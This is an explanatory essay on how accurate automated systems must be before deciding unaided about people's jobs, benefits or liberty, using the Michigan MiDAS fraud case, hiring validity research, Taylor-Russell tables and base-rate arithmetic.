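# How accurate must an AI system be before it may decide about people unaided?

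## Decisions about people and the case for a performance bar

Employers, banks, hospitals, benefits offices and courts make decisions about people by predicting what those people will do or inferring what they have done. An employer hires applicants who seem likely to do the job well, and a benefits office pursues claimants who seem to have cheated. Software now makes many of these predictions. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) reports that US courts apply pretrial risk tools to more than a million defendants a year. Those tools inform decisions about detention. In other settings, the software's output is the decision, and it takes effect without anyone reviewing the case first.

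A performance bar is the level of measured performance that a system must reach before it may decide in that way.

Some automated outcomes are not decisions about a person. A payment system that refuses a certain kind of card applies a preset rule without assessing anyone. A lettings platform does assess someone when it blocks a lease after weighing their rental history, payments and landlords' ratings. Both examples come from draft guidance by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*). The stakes also vary, from a recommended video to a refused benefit that can lead to someone losing their home. The case for a performance bar concerns high-stakes decisions about people's jobs, credit, housing, medical care, benefits or liberty.

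### Three arrangements

Software can take part in such a decision in three ways.

1. **Software advises.** A person must act before anything happens. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate.
2. **Software decides and a person can review.** The decision goes through by default, but someone can stop or change it. Baum and Laux's image here is a switch.
3. **Software decides unaided.** The decision takes effect without a person examining the case and being able to change the result.

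The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses four levels because it separates a tool that someone uses from a recommendation that someone approves case by case. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies those levels and adds the useful rule that the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop.

The middle arrangement is hard to classify. Suppose a bank's algorithm sets credit limits and an employee looks at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO treats this as a decision without meaningful human involvement, whereas slides by the OECD (2022) class credit scoring as a system with a human "on the loop". Judging each case separately is clearer. A decision was unaided unless a reviewer examined that case in time to change the result, even if a reviewer was available.

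Advice can also turn into unaided decision-making, sometimes without the institution noticing. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (2026) that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Most of them had thought their tools only supported decisions, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Because the employers volunteered, the finding can't be used to estimate how common the practice is, but it does show that an employer's own description of its process is weak evidence of how it makes decisions.

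### What happened in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS make findings of fraud. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs the procedure from court documents and interviews with attorneys. The system searched records of employers and claimants and flagged possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that claimants might have had no reason to check, and allowed ten days for a reply. A letter announcing the fraud charge followed. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from wages and tax refunds. A person could review the decision if the claimant appealed, but in most cases no person did.

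The state later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed and reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*). Across the whole review, most reversals involved claimants who had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. Because of the fraud findings, people lost homes and cars, and some went bankrupt (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants.

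The basic case for a performance bar starts from the loss of human review. A person who examines every case may reject the software's mistakes. Without that check, the mistakes become the institution's own, and a single flaw affects everyone whose records trigger it. Something else has to provide the assurance that review gave, and the obvious candidate is evidence, gathered before launch, of how often the system errs and in which direction.

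One could instead forbid unaided decisions, or at least the harmful ones. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, forbids the harmful ones by letting software queue households for human review but not reject them. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions combines a performance bar with a ban on some unaided decisions. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), institutions must test every system for accuracy and bias before launch, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels of impact.

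Human involvement does not guarantee accuracy, though. In Michigan the computer referred another 22,589 cases to an investigator, and the later review reversed 44% of those findings too. The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure what the investigators added, since the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement to the agency's spreading a worker's wages evenly over a whole quarter, which made it look as if the person had worked during weeks of claiming benefits. Staff who relied on the same faulty averages had little chance of catching the error.

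So a bar is worth having, but few rules specify how high it should be. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems without setting a number.

### Two examples and four cells

Two invented examples illustrate the problem. In the first, an employer fills 200 posts from 1,000 applicants, half of whom would do the job well. In the second, a benefits office wants software to find the 1% of its 10,000 claimants who commit fraud.

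Every decision in either example falls into one of four cells.

| Hiring | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hired** | True positive: a good hire | False positive: a bad hire | 200 |
| **Turned away** | False negative: a good applicant lost | True negative: a bad hire avoided | 800 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

| Benefit fraud | Committed fraud | Did not | Total |
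|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive: fraud found | False positive: an honest claimant accused | Depends on the system |
| **Left alone** | False negative: fraud missed | True negative: an honest claimant left in peace | Depends on the system |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

"Positive" means only that the system selected or flagged the person, which is good for an applicant and very bad for a claimant.

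The two examples differ in whether the total is fixed. The employer has 200 posts to fill, so a better system changes who gets them but not how many people do. The benefits office has no such limit and could flag ten people or a thousand.

The cells are hard to fill in because some outcomes are never observed. An employer learns how its hires turn out, but it never sees the rejected applicants at work. *Usefulness of Selection Devices*, a textbook chapter from Texas Wesleyan University, points out that the employer therefore knows how many people it turned away but not how many of them were good. A benefits office has the same problem with the claimants it never investigates.

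Weather forecasting provides an example of a table with all four cells filled. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) sets them out. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times and wrong 72 times. Of the 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, 2,680 were right and 23 were wrong. These four counts are enough to calculate every basic measure.

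| Term | Definition | Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right decisions of both kinds, as a share of all decisions | 2,708 of 2,803, or 96.6% |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that truly have the quality sought | 51 of 2,803, or 1.8% |
| Selection ratio | Share of all cases that the system selects or flags | 100 of 2,803, or 3.6% |
| Sensitivity | Of the cases with the quality, the share that the system selects or flags | 28 of 51, or 55% |
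| Specificity | Of the cases without the quality, the share that the system leaves alone | 2,680 of 2,752, or 97% |
| Positive predictive value | Of the cases that the system selects or flags, the share that truly have the quality | 28 of 100, or 28% |

In the hiring example the base rate is 50% and the selection ratio 20%. In the fraud example the base rate is 1%.

Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", while personnel selection researchers call the latter the "success ratio". "Base rate" can also have different meanings. The Texas Wesleyan chapter defines it as the share of current employees who perform well, but current employees differ from applicants because they have already passed one round of selection.

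Sensitivity, the share of guilty people a system catches, is easy to confuse with positive predictive value, the share of accused people who are guilty. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a standard example from breast cancer screening, with a base rate of 1%, sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but people asked for that figure, including physicians, often give the sensitivity instead.

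Research on hiring also uses the validity coefficient, written *r*. Most selection methods give each applicant a score, which the employer uses to predict a later outcome, such as job performance. Researchers call this outcome the criterion. The validity coefficient is the correlation between the score and the criterion. It runs from 0, where the score has no relation to the outcome, to 1, where it predicts the outcome perfectly. Decisions based on a score with high validity can still be wrong. A diagram in the Texas Wesleyan chapter shows a very strong predictor, with an *r* of about 0.91, and some points still fall in the two cells for wrong decisions.

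### Why "95% accurate" settles nothing

About two months after Finley reported that his tornado forecasts were 96.6% accurate, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%.

Accuracy can be misleading in the same way at the benefits office. A system that never flags anyone is right about all 9,900 honest claimants and wrong about the 100 others, so it is 99% accurate but finds no fraud. A system with 95% accuracy scores lower, yet it could be far better or even worse, depending on which 500 of its 10,000 decisions are wrong. It could catch all 100 frauds and accuse 500 honest people, or miss all 100 and accuse 400 honest people.

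In the hiring example, the same demand fails for the opposite reason, because no system could meet it. If 500 applicants would do well but there are only 200 posts, even a perfect system must reject 300 of them, so its accuracy by this count cannot exceed 70%.

Error rates need the same care. Carr gives MiDAS an error rate of 93%, citing a newspaper report from January 2017, before the state had finished its review. The 85% in the final review is a share of the *fraud findings*, which puts the positive predictive value of the computer's unappealed findings at about 15%, if the reviewers were right. The 93% should not be read as 7% accuracy, because accuracy across all of Michigan's claimants, most of whom the system may never have accused, could have been high throughout, even while the system took wages from people it had wrongly accused.

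### The bar for the system and the cut-off for the person

Most systems of this kind produce a score, and someone must choose the cut-off, which is the score above which the system selects or flags a person. The cut-off applies to individuals, whereas the performance bar applies to the system as a whole. Writers often use "threshold" for both. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss thresholds for accepting a model, while Pollanen discusses thresholds for labelling a defendant.

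Moving the cut-off does not make a system better at telling people apart. If the benefits office lowers it, the system catches more fraud but accuses more honest claimants, and raising it reduces both. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores leaves the trade-off between catches and false alarms unchanged, as long as people stay in the same order.

A system might clear the bar at one cut-off and fail it at another, so a test result is of little use unless it was measured at the cut-off the institution will use. The employer has the least freedom in choosing a cut-off, because the 200 posts largely determine it.

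### What a bar has to specify

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find that judging a system accurate enough involves four choices: which measures to use, how to weigh them against each other, what data to test on, and what result to accept. They stress that these are partly choices about which harms to tolerate. Unaided decisions about people raise further questions.

1. What does the accuracy figure measure? A manager's rating is not the same thing as good work, and agreeing with a human reviewer is not the same thing as being right.
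2. How common is the quality sought, how many people will the system select or flag, and how many right and wrong decisions follow?
3. What does each kind of error cost, and who pays for it?
4. Which human judge must the system beat: the average one, the best one, or the one who would in fact have handled the case?
5. How much testing is enough to show that the system meets the bar?
6. May the system pass hard cases to a person, and if so, which cases count towards its score?
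7. Is there anything that people can reasonably demand from a decision about them, beyond its being accurate?
8. Does any of this carry over to AI agents, which pursue a task through many steps and actions of their own?

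## What the accuracy figure measures

Every accuracy figure comes from comparing a system's output with some record. The record may show what happened later, such as whether a new hire did the job well or a defendant committed another crime. Often it is only another person's opinion of the same case, because opinions are easier and faster to collect than outcomes. Vendors can call the result of either comparison "accuracy". Psychologists who study hiring have worked on the harder comparison, with later outcomes, for more than a century, and their methods show what a serious claim of accuracy has to include.

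### From a score to a prediction

The work starts with a job analysis, a study of what people in the job do and what they need to know to do it. The analysis guides the choice of both the test and the criterion. In most studies the criterion is a supervisor's rating of overall performance, though some use output or staff turnover.

Next, the researcher has to link scores to the criterion, usually in one of two ways. In a predictive study, applicants take the test and the researcher waits to see how they perform. In a concurrent study, current employees take the test and the researcher compares their scores with their current performance. Concurrent studies are quicker, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that they make up about 80% of the studies behind the field's published averages. Either design yields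 a validity coefficient, *r*. Psychologists call this process criterion-related validation.

A scoring method tuned to data also needs to be tested on people whose data weren't used to tune it, a step called cross-validation. One such method is "empirically keyed" biodata, a questionnaire about an applicant's past in which each answer gets the weight that best separated good workers from poor ones in an earlier sample. With enough questions, some answers will separate them by luck, so the researcher applies the finished weights to new people and counts only that result. Cross-validation is more important with machine learning because some methods, as Campion (2025) notes in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, search for predictive patterns by trying every possible relationship in the data.

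Employers can also defend a test by showing that its content matches the job, as a typing test matches a typist's work. Psychologists call this content validation. It can be a good reason to use a test, but it produces no error rate, so it can't show that a system meets a performance standard.

### What the criterion leaves out

A high validity coefficient means little if the criterion is poor. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that supervisors' ratings may miss parts of performance and that researchers may know little about what the ratings capture. Most of what the field knows is based on those ratings. The reply was partly to Cucina and Hayes (2023), who had pointed out in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* that tests of cognitive ability predict how well someone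 aims and fires a handgun better than they predict a supervisor's rating of that person's overall work.

Objective counts have problems too. In one study of supermarket cashiers, researchers measured items processed per minute in four separate weeks. Speed in one week correlated at only .80 with speed in another, so chance had a fair amount of influence on a single week's count. People can also perform differently when they are observed. In the 1980s the US Army had soldiers carry out tasks such as fixing a broken radio while an observer with a checklist watched. Most people try hard for an hour with an observer present, but an employer may care more about how they work on an ordinary day.

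In the courts, the gap between the criterion and what judges want to predict is wider. Developers often use re-arrest records to train tools that predict reoffending. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues point to racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that different groups commit at similar rates. A model could therefore predict arrests well but crime badly. The benefits office's records of proven fraud have the same weakness.

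### Two corrections and a worked case

Even with a sensible criterion, the correlation in the raw data usually understates how well a score predicts. One reason is noise in the ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and no test can predict the part of a rating that depends on which supervisor gave it. Researchers measure the problem by correlating the two supervisors' ratings, which gives the reliability of the criterion. They then divide:

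corrected *r* = *r* ÷ √reliability

The other reason is range restriction. The employer in the hiring example sees only its 200 hires at work, just as courts can't see what detained defendants would have done if released. If the employer hired on the score, all 200 scored well, and small differences among high scorers are a poor guide to who will do better. Sackett, Berry and colleagues cite a 1984 review of cognitive ability tests in which the average correlation was .34 in studies of current employees, .30 in predictive studies where employers ignored the scores, and .26 where employers had used the scores to hire.

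To correct for this, a researcher needs *U*, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. The simplest formula, which the psychologist Robert Thorndike published in 1949, suits an employer that hired on this one score and nothing else:

corrected *r* = *Ur* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

Suppose the scores of the 200 hires correlate at .24 with their supervisors' ratings, and the ratings have a reliability of .64. The correction for reliability comes first, because the employer measured reliability on the hires as well. Dividing .24 by .80, the square root of .64, gives .30. Suppose also that scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among hires. The top of the second formula is then 1.5 × .30, or .45, and the bottom is the square root of 1.1125, or about 1.055, which gives a corrected correlation of .43.

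So an employer that observed .24 can report .43. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in the outcome that goes along with the score, so the two corrections raise that share from 6% to 18%. The corrected figure may be right, but it depends heavily on the inputs, and noisier ratings produce a larger correction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues give an average reliability of .61 for ratings of non-managerial staff and .46 for managers. With the managers' figure, the first step alone would have raised .24 to .35. They add that employers almost never hire on a single score, and that the usual case calls for other formulas, which have their own data requirements. Their advice, which an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) shortens to "when in doubt, don't correct", is to leave the correction out where the data are missing and tell the client that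 the figure is probably too low.

### How the accepted values fell

For about 25 years the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which ranked cognitive ability tests among the best predictors of job performance, with a correlation of .51. It printed only corrected values. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens reanalyzed the evidence and found that the usual correction for range restriction had often been far too large.

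Few studies report how widely applicants' scores varied, and those that do are generally predictive studies, in which the range of scores can be severely restricted. Earlier researchers mistakenly applied the average correction from those studies to all the others. Most of the others were concurrent studies, whose subjects had been hired by some other means, so their scores on the new test had lost little of their range.

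The table gives some of the old and new averages. Its last column gives the validity that each method falls below in about one setting in ten.

| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Low end, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same job-related questions for everyone, with set scoring) | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Biodata, empirically keyed | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work sample (the applicant does part of the job) | .54 | .33 | .21 |
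| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

Newer data account for some of the changes. The figure for cognitive ability may fall further, since an analysis of 113 studies from this century found a raw average of .16 and a corrected average of .23.

Structured interviews now have the highest correlation with job performance, at .42, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation in performance. For cognitive ability, the old estimate corresponded to more than 25%, as Kevin Murphy (2023) noted, and the new one corresponds to about 10%.

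If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a selection method with an *r* of .42 gives the higher score to the better of two randomly chosen applicants about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculate that combining six methods gives an *r* of .61, which corresponds to about 71%. Requiring an *r* of .80 would exclude every method in the table, including the interviews that people conduct now.

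The spread matters as much as the average. The validity of structured interviews mostly ranges from .18 to .66 across settings, partly because some employers design and run them more carefully than others. Sackett, Berry and colleagues use the averages to identify promising methods and warn against expecting the same values in a particular workplace. A vendor of AI interviews can't claim the .42 average either, because its product may have little in common with the interviews in those studies.

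### The dispute over the revision

Not all specialists accepted the lower figures. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the advice against correcting concurrent studies and set out conditions in which range restriction affects them. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that it favours correcting whenever the necessary information exists. It objects to correcting averages over many studies, most of which don't report how the employees were hired.

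They disagree about how strongly the new test correlates with whatever the employer originally hired on. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculate that range restriction becomes serious in a concurrent study only when that correlation exceeds about .70 and the employer hired no more than a tenth of applicants. Different kinds of selection method rarely correlate above .50. The critics can point to exceptions, such as an employer that replaces one ability test with another, but these would have to be common to justify the old averages.

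Other critics cited data from the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test that supplied much of the evidence on cognitive ability. Hunter had no figures for applicants, so he pooled workers from many jobs instead, and found that scores in the pool varied about 50% more than scores within a single job. Sackett, Berry and colleagues repeated this with a newer set of about 38,000 people, adjusted for the fact that applicants for one job vary less than workers in general, and found 6% more variation. Other researchers reanalyzed Hunter's data with the same adjustment, and their results imply about 16%. In the worked case above, *U* was 1.5. Changing it to 1.16 lowers the final answer from .43 to .34, and changing it to 1.06 lowers it to .32.

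Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, also trace overprediction to using national norms instead of recent local data on applicants. Schoen, in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, objects to any use of corrected values in selection, calling it a dubious practice.

The case that the old figures were too high looks strong. The size of the error is less certain, and the critics are right that making no correction biases the figure downwards. Anyone setting a minimum performance standard can avoid most of this argument by asking for both the raw and corrected correlations, along with the reliability and the *U* used in the correction. Without these, a buyer cannot check a vendor's corrected figure.

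### Agreement with recruiters

Campion reviews nearly 20 studies since 2016 on machine-learning scores in hiring and judges the evidence good enough to support using such scores. He applies two US standards, the federal Uniform Guidelines and SIOP's principles, and takes their most basic requirements to be that scores are job-related and reliable.

The earliest studies compared the software's scores with people's. One model's scores for job applications correlated with those of trained raters at about .60, roughly as closely as the raters' scores correlated with each other. Such agreement is useful to an employer that is happy with its raters and wants the work done faster, but it shows very little about job performance.

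Suppose a model's scores correlate at .60 with recruiters' ratings, and those ratings correlate at .19 with performance, the revised figure for unstructured interviews. Mathematically, the model's own correlation with performance could be anything from −.67 to .90. If the model reproduces what the recruiters respond to, plus some noise, the correlation is .60 × .19, or about .11. The model might also predict performance better than the recruiters do, by applying their better instincts more consistently. Finding out which is true requires data on performance.

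In Michigan, likewise, software that matched every fraud finding by the state's investigators would have shared the 44% that the later review reversed.

Several studies show that when software infers personality from text or video, its scores correlate with people's answers to questionnaires about themselves. Campion reports that nobody has yet shown these scores predict job performance, and the questionnaires themselves predict it only weakly.

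### Consistency on repetition

A score that changes each time the software runs can't be a good guide to anything stable about the applicant. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested how much scores varied on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Using free trials, staff posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). One member of staff applied to all ten legal posts with the same CV, and another did the same for the technical posts.

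Privacy International published the results in July in *Humanless Resources*. Talenteria scored the same legal CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the same technologist's CV between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent with the technologist's CV, giving it 28% in eight of ten attempts, but it gave a second CV for the same person 55% once and 78% another time. In Talenteria's video interviews with an AI interviewer, scripted answers for the legal post, repeated word for word, scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

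Such differences matter most near a cut-off. Privacy International set Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6. Applied to the first round of scores, that rule would have rejected the same legal candidate in two attempts out of ten. When the group ran the test with the rule switched on, the platform applied it inconsistently. It rejected two of the technologist's applications that had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

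Talenteria (2026) replied that some variability is expected and that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It has since moved to a newer model and changed its scoring, and it says employers should not use the product as the sole basis for a decision. Manatal did not respond. The point about human reviewers is fair, and the tests, with one person per job, were too small to calculate reliability. A swing of 1.7 points would do little harm if real applicants' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, but a great deal if most were between 5 and 7.

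Even if the vendor removed the variation completely, perhaps by averaging fifty scores for each CV, the employer would still not know whether the score predicts performance. A perfectly consistent score can be unrelated to performance, as it would be if the software ranked applicants by the length of their surnames.

The same two members of staff also applied with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement and a list of their previous jobs. Both platforms scored these higher, although one CV still contained the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" where a qualification should have been. Each applicant would have done the job equally well whichever CV they sent, so part of the score reflected the wording rather than the applicant. The group suspects that matching keywords explain the higher scores.

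### Prediction of performance

Some of the studies in Campion's review compared models' predictions with job outcomes, which is the comparison that matters. Models predicted performance and turnover among schoolteachers from their applications, the same outcomes among warehouse workers from assessments, and supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance staff from recorded interviews. Campion says these predictions were similar in strength to those of mental ability tests, "about 0.20 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected".

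The Sackett revision is a reason to doubt the .40. A raw correlation of .20 doubles only with the older, larger corrections. With a rating reliability of .60, the value Sackett's team used in 2022, and no correction for range restriction, .20 becomes about .26. That would correspond to 7% of the variation in performance, compared with 16% for .40. A correlation of .26 is respectable compared with the others in the table and better than that of an unstructured interview, but it is a modest basis for rejecting people without human review.

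Each of those studies also tested particular models on particular groups of workers, so their results don't carry over to a general-purpose language model that marks CVs out of ten. Such a model needs its own study. After auditing AI recruitment tools, the ICO similarly warned that recruiters may act on scores with "limited scientific validity".

In such a study, the employer would record the software's scores when people apply, hire without looking at them, and keep them from supervisors, who might otherwise rate people to match. Some months later, it would compare the scores with performance. This is harder with language models than with a paper test for two reasons. First, applicants now use the same technology to write their CVs, so a score that predicted performance when people wrote their own may stop doing so. Second, the product changes. Talenteria's scores came from a GPT-4-generation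 model during the tests and now come from GPT-5, so even with a good validation study of the first version, employers would not have known how well the second predicts performance.

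## How base rates turn accuracy into right and wrong decisions

An employer can't work out how many of its 200 hires will do the job well from its selection method's validity coefficient of .42 alone. In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that combine this correlation with the base rate (the share of applicants who would do the job well) and the selection ratio (the share of applicants hired). The tables give the success ratio, which is the share of hires who will do the job well, or the positive predictive value of a hiring decision.

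### From a correlation to four cells

Each applicant is a dot on a chart, with scores on the horizontal axis and later performance on the vertical axis. Taylor and Russell assume that scores and performance each follow a bell curve and that the dots form an oval cloud, which gets thinner as *r* rises.

Two lines divide the cloud into four parts. The horizontal line marks the lowest performance that counts as doing the job well, so if half of the applicants are suitable, it runs through the middle of the cloud. The vertical line marks the cut-off score, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the average if the employer hires one applicant in ten. The parts correspond to the cells of the hiring table: good hires at the top right, bad hires at the bottom right, good applicants lost at the top left, and bad hires avoided at the bottom left.

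The success ratio is the top-right part divided by everything to the right of the vertical line. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to a piece of statistical software, writes this as an integral, but it is easier to follow for one applicant at a time. Measure scores and performance in standard deviations from the average. An applicant's expected performance is then *r* times their score, and their actual performance varies around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). So:

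chance of doing the job well = Φ((*r* × score − performance line) ÷ √(1 − *r*²))

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. The success ratio is the average of this chance over everyone hired.

One entry in the 1939 tables covers an employer that hires one applicant in ten when half are suitable, using a test whose correlation with job performance (*r*) is .50. An applicant who barely reaches the cut-off has a 77% chance of doing the job well, and one who scores two standard deviations above average has an 88% chance. The average across all hires is 84%, so an employer that hires 100 of 1,000 applicants gets 84 good hires, compared with 50 if it chose at random. It reaches 84% by hiring only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, even though a correlation of .50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in performance.

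### The employer with 200 posts

The employer in the running example hires one applicant in five, so its cut-off is lower, at 0.84 standard deviations above the average. The table shows the model's results for 1,000 applicants at four levels of validity. The middle two levels are the current estimates for cognitive ability tests and structured interviews.

| | Lottery (*r* = 0) | *r* = .31 | *r* = .42 | Perfect test (*r* = 1) |
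|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good hires | 100 | 135 | 147 | 200 |
| Bad hires | 100 | 65 | 53 | 0 |
| Good applicants lost | 400 | 365 | 353 | 300 |
| Bad hires avoided | 400 | 435 | 447 | 500 |
| Success ratio | 50% | 67% | 74% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 20% | 27% | 29% | 40% |

With structured interviews, the employer makes 47 more good hires than it would by lottery, but roughly one hire in four still turns out badly.

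The last row shows why sensitivity is a poor minimum standard for hiring systems. Because posts are scarce, even a perfect test rejects 60% of suitable applicants, so requiring a system to accept 80% of them would ban every possible system. Most of a suitable applicant's risk of rejection comes from the shortage of posts, and better software can reduce that risk only slightly.

In the model, at an *r* of .42, the last person hired has a 65% chance of doing the job well, and the first person rejected has practically the same chance.

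The success ratio depends on the employer's circumstances as much as on the test. With *r* still at .42, the ratio drops from 74% to 64% if the employer hires half of its applicants instead of a fifth, and rises to 79% if it hires a tenth. The base rate has an even larger effect. If the employer hires a fifth of the applicants for an easy job that 90% of them would do well, the same test gives a success ratio of 98%. For a hard job that only 10% would do well, the ratio is 23%, and even a perfect test could reach only 50%, since there would be 100 suitable applicants for 200 posts.

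So a vendor can't honestly promise a success ratio without knowing who applies and how many the employer will hire. Meeting a demand for "90% good hires" also doesn't show that a system is accurate in the easy job, because hiring applicants at random would meet it too.

### Running the model backwards

An institution setting a performance bar usually starts with how many bad decisions it will tolerate and works out how good the system must be. *A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors* (Waller, 2023) describes software that finds any one of the model's four quantities from the other three, so an employer can enter a target success ratio and solve for validity. For the employer with 200 posts and 1,000 applicants, half of them suitable, the results are as follows.

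| Target success ratio | Bad hires among 200 | Validity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | .36 |
| 75% | 50 | .44 |
| 80% | 40 | .53 |
| 90% | 20 | .71 |
| 95% | 10 | .80 |
| 99% | 2 | .90 |

Structured interviews, with an *r* of .42, fall just short of the 75% target. The combination of six methods for which Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculated an *r* of .61 would give a success ratio of about 85%. Nothing in the research on hiring comes near the .71 needed for 90%. An employer that insists on 90% before letting software decide in effect rules software out, and by the same standard it should not trust its own interviewers.

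With an *r* of .42, the employer would have to hire only the top 0.7% of applicants to reach a success ratio of 90%, so it would need nearly 30,000 applicants for its 200 posts.

Employers can also require applicants to pass more than one test. The guide to the Thomas-Owen-Gunst extension works through a case from 1977 in which 60% of applicants are suitable and each of two tests has a validity of .70. If each test passes about 35% of applicants, 20% pass both, and 97% of those are suitable. Most employers have much weaker tests, but the case shows that the performance bar should apply to the whole procedure, since the number of bad hires depends on all the stages together.

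### Where the model can mislead

Real data may not form the neat oval cloud assumed here. In *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, Allred constructs two sets of 1,000 applicants in which the test has the same validity, .65. In the first set, high scorers all do well but low scorers range from terrible to excellent. In the second, low scorers all do badly and high scorers vary. With the same cut-off, the test makes the same share of correct decisions in both sets. But in the first set it produces almost no bad hires and rejects many good applicants, while in the second it rejects no good applicants and lets in many bad ones. An employer that fears bad hires should prefer the first pattern, but could not tell from the correlation alone which one it had.

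Allred's remedy is an expectancy table, which counts how many people in each band of scores went on to succeed. An employer with enough data for such a table should prefer it to the model. Range restriction affects the table less than it affects the validity coefficient, but it still leaves few or no people in the low-scoring bands.

The model also requires a sharp line between good and bad performance, which few jobs have. Someone has to choose where to draw it, and the results depend heavily on that choice. If the employer decides that only the top 30% of applicants would meet its standard, rather than the top half, the success ratio at an *r* of .42 falls from 74% to 53%, even though the software and the applicants are the same. A vendor could improve its figures by lowering the standard. The model also counts a barely adequate hire and a brilliant one as equally good.

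Finally, the pool of applicants has to stay the same. If half of the people offered a post turn it down, regardless of their scores, the employer has to make offers to the top 400 to fill its 200 posts. Its success ratio falls from 74% to 67%, about the same loss as from replacing structured interviews with cognitive ability tests. The best applicants may well have the most offers elsewhere, which would make the loss larger. A new advertisement that attracts weaker applicants also reduces the success ratio, because it lowers the base rate.

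Even when every assumption holds, the success ratio is an average, so a bad year is weak evidence that the system has got worse. According to the software guide, an employer who makes 20 hires, each with a 91% chance of success, has only a 73% chance of getting at least 18 good ones.

### When the outcome is rare

The benefits office can count its errors using only the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate, without any of these assumptions. But it is much easier to go wrong here, because only 1% of its claimants commit fraud.

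Suppose a vendor offers software with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of the 100 claimants who committed fraud, it flags 95. Of the 9,900 honest claimants, it wrongly flags 5%, which is 495. Altogether it flags 590 people, of whom 95, or 16%, are guilty. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

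The result is close to the 15% of MiDAS's unappealed findings that Michigan's review upheld. The base rate of fraud among Michigan's claimants isn't known, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a system that is right about 95% of guilty people and 95% of innocent people can produce mostly false accusations.

If the vendor tested the software on 1,000 cases, half of them fraud, 95% of the people it flagged would have been guilty. The vendor could report that figure honestly, but it would be useless to the benefits office, because a positive predictive value applies only where the base rate is about the same.

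Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, complained that researchers who published psychological tests almost never reported base rates, so readers couldn't tell whether the tests were useful. They argued that a test has to produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as its predictive value.

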